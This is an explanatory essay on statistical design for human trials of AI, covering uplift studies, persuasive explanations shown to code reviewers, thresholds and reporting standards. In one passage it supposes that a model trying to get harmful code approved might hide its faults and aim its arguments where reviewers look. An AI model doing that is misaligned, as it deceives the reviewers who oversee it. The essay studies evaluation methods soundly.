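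In the survey by Vereschak and colleagues, the median study had 48 participants. Suppose researchers divide 48 people into two groups of 24, and the treatment really raises trust by 0.4 standard deviations. They have only about a 28% chance of a significant result. The observed difference has to be at least 0.57 standard deviations to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction will overstate the effect by 40% or more. If journals prefer significant results, the published effects will be too large, which helps explain why effects in psychology shrank when studies were repeated. Studies in which each person tries every condition need fewer people, so a sample of 48 isn't always too small.

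Rare outcomes need much larger samples. In the laboratory biology trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of the internet-only group completed all three core tasks. Suppose AI doubled that rate to 13.2%. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold (counting differences in either direction), and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The bracket is 0.062 + 0.115, about 0.176, and the squared difference is 0.0044, so n is about 320 per group, compared with 76 and 77 in the trial.

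| Success without AI and with it | People per group, 5% threshold | People per group, 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% and 13.2% | 320 | 540 |
| 6.6% and 19.8% | 100 | 170 |
| 18.8% and 40.4% | 70 | 110 |

The last row shows the assumptions Hong and colleagues made when they planned the trial. Their sample was large enough under those assumptions, but the tasks proved much harder than experts and pilot tests had suggested. With the actual success rate, the trial had about a 28% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. The researchers estimate a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, using a test that looks only for a benefit. They say the trial was underpowered. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so on this outcome the data are compatible with AI cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

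Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the ten-person trial at Los Alamos, reject this reasoning. They argue that people's aptitude and motivation vary too much for formal hypothesis tests to make sense in uplift studies, and that researchers should instead record in detail how people use the AI and where they fail. Such observation can be useful. In early sessions, for example, an AI model kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. But large differences between people are a reason to recruit more of them. A detailed record of five people per group can show how an AI helped or misled someone, but it can't show how often that would happen among other people.

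### Noisy measures need larger samples

Random error in a measure also raises the number of people a trial needs. Suppose a treatment raises trust by 4 points and people's true trust has a standard deviation of 10, so the standardised effect is 0.4. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.5, random error contributes as much variance to the scores as true trust does, and the standard deviation of the scores grows to about 14. The treatment still adds 4 points, but the standardised effect falls to 0.4 × √0.5, or about 0.28. For 80% power, the trial then needs about 200 people per group instead of 100.

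The required sample is inversely proportional to the reliability, so asking each person more questions can partly replace recruiting more people. In the earlier example, the measure of a person's reliance had a reliability of 0.41 with eight decisions and 0.74 with 32. To detect a true effect of 0.4, researchers would need about 240 people per group with eight decisions each, or about 130 with 32. The longer session may tire people, but it is often cheaper than recruiting another 220 participants, especially if they are doctors.

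### Many chances of a positive result

If a treatment has no effect, a test at the 5% threshold has a 5% chance of producing a false positive. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive rises to about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Researchers studying trust and reliance can easily run far more than ten analyses on one trial. Suppose an explanation has no effect on anyone. The researchers have two trust questionnaires and five measures of reliance, such as the switch fraction and RAIR. They can analyse everyone, only novices or only experts, and can include or exclude people who failed an attention check. That gives 7 × 3 × 2 = 42 possible analyses. If these were independent and each used a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 88%. The analyses overlap heavily, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

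This is a problem even if nobody runs all 42. A researcher may notice that novices seem to accept more correct advice with the explanation, think of a good reason why they would, and test only that. She has run one test, but if the data had been different, she would have found some other pattern equally convincing. The statisticians Gelman and Loken call this the "garden of forking paths".

It is hard to know how often this happens, but multiple testing is normal. The Behavioural Security and Privacy Group (2025) collected 64 studies of security tools for software developers and counted 467 hypothesis tests, an average of about seven per study. Researchers can also use pilot studies to try out several measures before choosing which to use in the main experiment. *What Do We Mean by “Pilot Study”* (2026) examined 904 CHI papers that mention a pilot and found that they report little about the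 pilots' results.

In the biology trial, whether the advantage of AI in cell culture was statistically significant depended on which participants were analysed. The p-value was 0.059 among everyone assigned to a group and 0.025 among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Reporting only the second figure would have made the trial look like a clear success, but Hong and colleagues report both and had named a different main outcome in advance.

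Naming one main outcome in advance is the simplest protection. Researchers who want to test ten outcomes can instead use a significance threshold of 0.5% for each, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive at about 5% but requires about 70% more people. Researchers can still change their plan after preregistering it. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues preregistered their own audit, then found that the planned test was unreliable for percentages close to 0 or 100. They replaced the test and reported the change, so readers can see that there was a good reason for it.

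### Thirty decisions are not thirty people

Experiments on AI advice often collect many decisions from each participant, and researchers sometimes analyse these decisions as if each came from a different person. But one person's decisions resemble each other, since someone who distrusts computers, for example, may reject advice throughout the experiment.

Suppose 20 people in each group make 30 decisions each, and any two decisions by the same person correlate at 0.2. The 600 decisions in a group are worth fewer than 600 independent ones, by a factor called the design effect:

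design effect = 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.2 = 6.8

The 600 decisions therefore contain about as much information as 88 decisions from 88 different people. If researchers treat them as independent, their margin of error will be too small by a factor of √6.8, or 2.6. When the treatment has no effect, they will find a "significant" difference about 45% of the time instead of 5%. The easiest correction is to give each person a single score, such as the share of wrong advice they accepted, and compare the 20 scores in one group with the 20 in the other. Multilevel models, which estimate the variation between people and between decisions separately, also correct the error and use more of the data.

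AI may help some people more than others, and measuring that variation takes more participants, even when each person works both with and without AI. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a trial in which five people tried to reproduce the computations in 20 published papers and worked faster with an AI agent. Adding another hundred papers would give a more precise estimate for these five people but would reveal little about anyone else. All five were co-authors of the study, so they knew what result the team was looking for. The team published logs of the sessions so that others could check for bias.

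A small set of cases can create the same problem. If everyone judges the same 16 hotel reviews, the result may depend on something peculiar to those reviews, however many people take part.

### A stricter threshold for new claims

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about the effects of AI, on the grounds that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. The recommendation follows a 2018 proposal by Benjamin and colleagues.

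Suppose researchers run 100 trials of new ideas, ten of which work, and each trial has 80% power at the 5% significance threshold. On average, they will find eight real effects and 4.5 false ones, so about a third of their discoveries will be wrong. At a 0.5% threshold, the same trials will produce only 0.45 false positives on average, but their power will fall to 50%, so they will find only five of the real effects. Restoring the power to 80% takes about 70% more people.

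One objection to a stricter threshold is that some of the effects it misses could be harms. At the 0.5% threshold, the biology trial would have had about an 8% chance of detecting a doubling in success. If a developer treats a non-significant result as permission to release a model, a stricter threshold or a smaller trial makes release easier.

The guidelines partly meet this objection. They apply the threshold only to new causal claims, and they recommend reporting effect sizes and confidence intervals throughout and grading evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of significant or not. A possible harm with a p-value of 0.03 would then remain on record as suggestive. The 0.5% threshold seems sensible for a company claiming that its tutor improves learning. But neither threshold can establish that a model is safe, because failing to detect a harm is different from ruling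 it out. To rule out a harm, the upper end of the confidence interval matters more, and in the biology trial it was 2.62.

A strict threshold also does not protect against measuring the wrong thing. The guidelines cite Vazire and colleagues, who argue that psychology's reformers focused on statistical problems and neglected the other kinds of validity.

### Results that outsiders cannot see

Commercial and security concerns keep some results unpublished, probably including those of three uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees. Other results appear only as short summaries in the documents that companies release with a new model. One interviewee complained that these summaries omit even basic facts about the test: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?"

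If the decision to publish depends on the result, the published results will be misleading even if every trial is sound. Suppose a model truly raises scores by 5 points, and a company runs many trials whose estimates vary around 5 with a standard deviation of 5. If it publishes only the estimates below 5, the published estimates will average about 1 point. Academic journals tend to have the opposite bias, because they prefer papers that found an effect. There is no evidence here that AI companies select their results this way, but outsiders cannot rule it out unless they know how many trials took place.

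Researchers have good reason to keep some information secret, because a full report of a misuse trial could show attackers which steps AI makes easier and where amateurs usually fail. They can often still publish a good deal. Hong and colleagues asked a board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security to assess the risks of publication, and the board approved publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board, so it was not fully independent of them.

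Interviewees told Paskov and colleagues that the main choice is how much detail to give each audience. Under tiered access, the public might get the design and main result, while a regulator or an approved reviewer sees the rest. Outside researchers can ask for a contract that guarantees their right to publish, but those who depend on the company for access to its model may be unable to insist on one.

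Tiered access works only if the approved reviewers rerun the analysis as well as read the full report. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a 2026 finding that about a quarter of articles contain significant coding errors, even in fields that require authors to share data and code. Any reader might catch such an error when the data are open, but only the approved reviewers can check for it when the data are closed. Rerunning the analysis then takes time and statistical skill as well as a security clearance.

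## Designing a trial that can inform a safety decision

Suppose a company's AI agent writes changes to its customers' software, and each change takes effect only after one of the customer's programmers has reviewed and approved it. The company trained the newest version of the agent partly on users' ratings, and its explanations have become much more persuasive. Before releasing it, the managers want to know whether a persuasive explanation makes people approve more faulty work. It is better to decide before the trial which result would lead to which action than to argue afterwards about what the result means, because that decision determines whom to recruit, what to measure and how large the trial has to be.

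### From the decision to a threshold

The managers can release the new version as it is or make it write plain explanations, as the old version does. Their choice depends on how many faulty changes professional reviewers approve. A trial showing that students find the new explanations more trustworthy would not help them much.

They also need to know how large an increase would matter. Suppose the agent writes 10,000 changes a year, 400 of them faulty. With plain explanations, reviewers approve 30% of the faulty changes, so 120 get through. The managers decide that the company could repair the damage from up to 40 more. Forty is a tenth of 400, so they set the threshold at a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of faulty changes approved. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends deriving a threshold from a practical limit instead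 of picking a round number. Statistics can't supply that limit, and a customer whose payroll system might fail could reasonably want a lower one.

The managers should also decide what to do if the trial is inconclusive. If they will keep the plain explanations unless the trial rules out a large increase, they have a reason to pay for a trial big enough to settle the question, which they would not have if they planned to release the new version unless the trial proved harm. Anthropic took the cautious course with Claude Opus 4, adding extra protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons (Anthropic, *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, 2025).

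Companies set some thresholds in advance. According to its May 2025 report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic had committed to treating a score below 0.6 on a set of AI research tasks as ruling out the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. Both new models scored below 0.4. Another threshold required that fewer than half of the participants in a staff survey believe Claude could completely automate a junior researcher's work. None of the four participants believed it, but if they had been a random sample of the staff, the true share of believers could still have been as high as 53%, which is above the threshold. Anthropic described the survey as an initial, qualitative measure.

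A company can also change its threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but a trial that found significant help would have triggered action under the old wording and might not under the new one. Companies should therefore publish any change of threshold and the reasons for it.

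### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

Suppose the company runs its trial. Here are three possible 95% confidence intervals for the change in the share of faulty work approved:

| Interval, in percentage points | Statistically significant? | Compared with the threshold of +10 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to +8 | No | Entirely below | Release the persuasive explanations |
| −1 to +13 | No | Across | Keep plain explanations, or run a larger trial |
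| +12 to +26 | Yes | Entirely above | Keep plain explanations |

A paper could report either of the top two results as "no significant difference". But an increase of 13 points would let through 52 more faulty changes a year, and the managers had decided that they could cope with at most 40. The interval from −1 to +13 therefore leaves open whether the increase would be too large for them, whereas the interval from −6 to +8 indicates that it would not. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI models that make decisions, reports open results of this kind as "no difference detected" and never treats them as evidence that two methods perform equally well.

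A significant difference can also be too small to matter. If a much larger trial gave an interval from +2 to +6, the managers would know that persuasive explanations do some harm and could still release them under their own rule. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether the software around a model changes its scores on safety benchmarks. The researchers chose 2 percentage points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a release decision. Averaged across four benchmarks, one type of software, ReAct, made a statistically significant difference that was within 2 points. When the researchers looked at each benchmark separately, they could establish that the difference was within 2 points for only three of the four.

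Researchers with no particular decision in mind can report the smallest increase their data rule out, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a different kind of test. For the interval from −1 to +13, they would say that the trial rules out increases above 13 points. Readers can then apply their own thresholds, provided they chose them before seeing the result.

The threshold's units also matter. In the laboratory biology trial by Hong and colleagues, the difference between the groups' rates of success at all three core tasks has a rough interval from −10 to +7 percentage points. The trial therefore rules out a 15-point gain, which Luca Righetti gives as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. It does not rule out a doubling of the success rate, because doubling the control group's 6.6% adds fewer than 7 points. Someone worried about the total number of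 capable people might prefer a threshold in percentage points, while someone who estimates risk by multiplying a long chain of probabilities might want a ratio.

Very small trials can rule out almost nothing. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and saw no evidence that its model helped. But the procedures were basic and the people without AI also did surprisingly well, so the model had little room to help. Anthropic concluded that the pilot was not strong evidence either way.

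*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares current AI testing with early drug approvals, when regulators took the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety. Thalidomide was one of the failures that followed. The paper also defends clean results from larger tests, and a simple calculation supports this. If a model gave harmful answers to 1% of prompts, the chance of seeing none in 520 independent prompts would be about 0.5%. A clean result would therefore be good evidence that the rate is below 1%, at least for prompts like those in the test.

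### A trial of persuasive explanations

To test the new agent, the researchers need code whose faults they already know. They collect 200 changes that the agent has made to real software and prepare two versions of each, one sound and one with a single fault copied from the agent's past mistakes. Automated tests that the reviewers can't see confirm which version works, and two engineers also check this independently. For each change, some reviewers see only the sound version and others see only the faulty one, so the faulty changes are neither longer nor more obscure than the sound ones.

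The agent then writes a plain and a persuasive explanation for each version. Both recommend approval, make the same factual claims and are about the same length. If only the persuasive explanations recommended approval, or if they contained more information, the researchers couldn't tell whether people were responding to the style. The researchers generate and store all the explanations in advance, using one recorded version of the model, so that an update during the trial can't change what anyone reads. Before the trial starts, a separate group of programmers rates a sample of the explanations to check that the persuasive ones are more persuasive than the plain ones. If they weren't, finding no effect would mean little.

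Holding the facts constant makes the trial less realistic. Without that constraint, the agent might mention a failed test in a plain explanation but omit it from a persuasive one, and the trial would miss the resulting harm. The researchers could add a third group whose explanations the agent wrote freely. They could then measure the effect of the whole style, but not identify which part of it caused the harm.

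The participants are programmers who review code as part of their job. The researchers randomly assign each participant to one style of explanation, since someone who saw both might guess the purpose of the trial. Participants know, as they would at work, that some changes may be faulty, but they learn about the two styles only afterwards. They earn a bonus for each correct approval or rejection. If reviewers normally run the code or ask another AI to check it, people in both groups may do so, and the researchers record how often they do.

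The trial has two main outcomes, the share of faulty changes that people approve and the share of sound changes that they reject. Suppose people with plain explanations approve 30% of faulty changes and reject 10% of sound ones. The persuasive group might then do any of the following:

| Persuasive group | Faulty changes approved | Sound changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Worse at spotting faults | 42% | 10% |
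| More lenient about everything | 42% | 4% |
| More suspicious of everything | 15% | 25% |

At the company's volume, the reviewers in the bottom row would stop 60 more faulty changes a year but reject 1,440 more sound ones, perhaps because they took the persuasive explanations for a sales pitch and became wary of all the agent's work. Their employers might well stop using them as reviewers. If the trial measured only faulty approvals, this result would look like a great success, so the managers set a second threshold, which allows the share of sound changes rejected to rise by less than 5 points.

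The researchers also ask a random half of each group to fill in a trust questionnaire partway through. The answers may help explain a change in approvals, but the decision does not depend on them. If the persuasive explanations raised trust and reviewers still caught as many faults, the managers would have no reason to object.

The fault rate is harder to set, because people look less closely when faults are rare. If half of the changes were faulty, reviewers would soon learn to be suspicious, and the trial could miss an effect that appears in ordinary work. But in the company's real work only 4% of changes are faulty, so a reviewer who saw 40 changes at that rate would see only one or two faulty ones, too few to measure how well that reviewer catches faults.

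A fault rate of 10% is a reasonable compromise and gives each reviewer four faulty changes. If reviewers differ moderately from one another and the persuasive style has no effect, the trial would need about 110 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point increase. It would need only about 50 per group if half of the changes were faulty. To check whether the fault rate alters the effect of persuasive explanations, the researchers could randomly give some reviewers a higher rate. If the explanations do more harm when faults are rarer, they probably do even more at 4%, and the managers should leave a safety margin below the threshold. Mixing the planted faults into people's normal work for several months would be more realistic but more expensive. It would require their consent and a later check that stops any planted fault from taking effect.

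Before recruiting anyone, the researchers publish their outcomes, thresholds and analysis plan. They give each reviewer one score per outcome, compare the two groups' averages, and analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to. The managers will release the persuasive explanations only if the upper end of the 95% interval is below 10 points for faulty approvals and below 5 points for sound rejections. Because both conditions must hold, using two outcomes doesn't increase the chance of wrongly judging the explanations safe.

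### What the result would license

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a sentence with blanks for the people, the AI, the comparison, the outcome, the effect and the period. Its purpose is to expose overstatement, since a claim that won't fit the blanks usually goes beyond the evidence. Filled in for the best of the three results, it might read:

"Professional programmers who reviewed this agent's code over four sessions approved 1 percentage point more of the faulty changes with persuasive explanations than with plain ones (95% interval −6 to +8)."

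If rejections of sound changes also stayed within their limit, the result would justify releasing the new explanations to similar customers. It would not show that human review is a good safeguard, because reviewers in both groups approved about 30% of the faulty changes. The faults were also ordinary mistakes, whereas a model trying to get harmful code approved might hide its faults better and aim its arguments at the places where a reviewer would look. The result also would not apply to doctors reading an AI's diagnosis, or to programmers who had gone a year without finding a fault.

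An interval from +12 to +26 would justify keeping the plain explanations. Before choosing a remedy, the managers would still need the reviewing times, and perhaps another trial, to tell whether people had trusted the agent more or had just spent less time reading the code.

### Guidelines and reporting standards

Several groups have written advice that would help a team plan or report such a trial:

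| Source | What it adds | Does it cover trials of AI users? | Testing and adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* | Five principles and 33 guidelines, from planning to data sharing | Yes | Not yet tested |
| Paskov and colleagues | Nine solutions proposed by people who have run trials | Yes | No test of the set as a whole |
| CONSORT-AI | 14 extra items for reports of clinical trials | Yes, in medicine | Extends a checklist that medical researchers widely use |
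| STREAM | 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities | Only as preliminary advice | Applied to three company reports |

The newest of these, *Principles and Guidelines* (May 2026), combines the four types of validity with a principle on transparency and repeatability. Its 33 guidelines include naming one main outcome in advance, giving both groups the same interface apart from the AI, and recording harms such as loss of skill in both groups. Its advice on null results is too thin for a safety decision. It tells researchers to set a threshold for practical importance before the analysis, but suggests considering equivalence tests only when they expect little or no effect.

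Its section on transparency is more useful. It sets out four levels: disclosing what the researchers did, sharing data, having an outsider verify the work, and repeating the study. It cites a large project in the social sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely matched its numbers. Agreement on the broad conclusion isn't enough when a decision depends on whether an interval ends at 8 or 11, so an outside team should rerun the analysis before the managers act.

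The document acknowledges that nobody has piloted its guidelines or shown that studies following them are better, and it calls for expert review and pilot tests before anyone uses them to design studies or inform policy. It also argues against adopting only some of them, since strength on one principle can't make up for a gap in another, but following them all is a lot to ask of a small team. Until someone tests the guidelines, they are best used as a list of things to consider.

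Paskov and colleagues collected their solutions from the same 16 interviews as the nine challenges, and present them as options, not recommendations. Besides fixed model versions and standard control conditions, interviewees proposed a shared library of tasks, so that each team would not have to invent and test its own. One suggested having AI agents attempt a task before people do, to find loopholes cheaply. Another pointed out that companies often release products in stages. If capacity or geography determines who gets a model first, researchers can compare early and late users at little cost. That might suit the company with the persuasive agent, but not a developer worried about weapons, because the early users would already have the model.

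CONSORT is a checklist for reporting randomised trials, and CONSORT-AI extended it in 2020 to clinical trials of AI. The added items include the version of the algorithm and how people interacted with it. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, CONSORT-AI assumes that the AI stays the same during the trial, which is often untrue of a commercial chatbot. Trials outside medicine can use CONSORT itself, and Hong and colleagues followed its 2025 edition in their biology trial. They registered their statistical plan after the trial had started but before they learned who was in which group.

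STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, is the most useful of the four on thresholds. It asks developers to state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and when they chose those scores. It also asks how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether any of them disagreed about the risk. Its main criteria exclude human uplift studies, but an appendix gives provisional advice on them. For example, training only the AI group to use the model may also teach that group some biology and inflate the result, so it may be better to train both groups.

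Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were partly met by at least one report and seven were met by none. No report stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusion about the model's biological and chemical abilities. The Claude 4 report did set a fixed threshold for AI research ability, so developers can evidently do this. All three companies published their reports before STREAM existed, and all three researchers had helped write it. The exercise shows that people can apply the criteria, but not that developers have adopted them or that adopting them leads to better decisions.

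Government bodies give similar advice. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state what use a test is meant to inform, which configuration of the system they tested and how uncertain the results are. Such standards mainly help readers see how a trial was done, but a team could report every detail and still have measured the wrong thing.

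AI companies have run few human uplift trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of an index that compares AI developers on safety, listed such a trial for only one of seven companies in July 2025. That trial, run by Anthropic, tested how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon and had eight to ten people per group.

### What it takes to run one

The biology trial cost $1.9 million, according to Righetti's METR post on what he learned from running it. By his figures, one leading biology benchmark cost an estimated $0.4 million and another cost $2.9 million. Developers can reuse a benchmark on each new model, but he notes that models now beat most of these benchmarks within months, which brings the yearly costs of trials and benchmarks closer together.

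He considers staffing a bigger obstacle than money. Four people worked on the trial full-time for over a year, designing and piloting tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. Someone then had to search hundreds of pages for places where the AI had given bad advice. A permanent team could work faster, and most of the costs are fixed.

A larger trial would still be expensive. The $1.9 million total comes to about $12,400 per participant. Detecting a doubling of the control group's actual success rate would take about 640 people and cost nearly $8 million if costs rose in proportion. Some costs are fixed, so the true figure would be lower, but a company or government that wants a clear answer about rare successes should expect to pay more than $1.9 million.

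The team also registered experts' forecasts before the results were in. Righetti found these very useful as a reference point because they showed that the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters. Without them, people could have claimed afterwards that they had expected it. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that researchers should also ask decision-makers in advance what each possible result would mean for the real world. If every decision-maker would release the model whatever the result, researchers would learn early that the trial would not affect their decision.

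Safeguards against misuse take months to build, so Righetti wants companies to start building them well before a trial shows that they are needed. This implies two thresholds, a lower one for starting work on safeguards and a higher one for requiring them to be in place.

### How long a result lasts

Four leading AI models came out while the biology trial was running. Companies typically release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, which is too little time for an eight-week trial. Righetti therefore proposes separate trials about every six months, and more often later. Developers would keep using benchmarks to test each new model, and the trials would show how far the benchmark scores can be trusted. He also mentions a continuous trial, with new participants joining as new models appear.

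Benchmark scores need to be checked against human performance. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities, yet novices with similar models did not complete the core laboratory tasks significantly more often than novices without them. But each trial links benchmark scores to human performance for only one generation of models. Trials every six months would cover four generations in two years, and a new model might still score higher than any model tested. Including an older model in each trial would show whether a change in performance came from the new model or from participants' growing skill with AI. This would require another group of participants, and therefore either more money or less precision.

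Trial results can go out of date quickly. Anthropic cites a 2023 experiment that found no significant difference between attack plans written with language models and those written with the internet alone. By mid-2025, people in Anthropic's own trial who had Claude Opus 4 wrote much better plans than people with only the internet. That trial was small and the two studies differed in other ways, but a sensible regulator would not have relied on the 2023 result in 2025. Even under Righetti's schedule, a trial that took six months to produce results would be six months old when it first informed a decision and a year old when the next one replaced it.

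Human tests may also be hard to run quickly enough to keep up with new models. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of how Anthropic judged a 2026 model's ability to help design novel weapons, agrees with the company that the model probably falls below the threshold. But it notes that the judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons, and warns that such slow evaluations may become impractical or outdated. It recommends new automated tests as well as more experts. Automated tests would be faster, but someone would still have to check whether their results indicate what people can do.

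Some trials are much easier to repeat. For example, the company with the persuasive agent can keep its 200 changes, use each new version of the agent to generate new explanations, and recruit new reviewers. When it publishes a result, it should say what would make it repeat the trial, such as a new model or a sharp fall in the fault rate.

A result can also be too low already when it is published, because participants don't get all they could from the model. In the biology trial, for example, some never uploaded an image. Outside developers may also take months to build tools that make a model more useful. Righetti accepts that trials may underestimate what people can do with a model in the real world, and says that if they do, they can't be the only basis for judging risk. Training participants helps. Researchers could also add a group of highly skilled AI users and compare its result with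 the threshold, since skilled users give some idea of what others might manage a year later.

Righetti's schedule depends on being able to reverse a release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a danger. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, it can't recall the copies. Righetti says his proposal doesn't work for such releases, or when the gap between trials is too long or the stakes during it are too high.

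The trial has to come before a release of that kind. It should test the model without safeguards, because people who have the weights can often remove them, and the threshold should allow for users becoming more skilled. If the interval still crosses the threshold, the developer should wait. Waiting delays the benefits to everyone who would have used the model well, and a developer that finds this delay too long can fund a larger trial.
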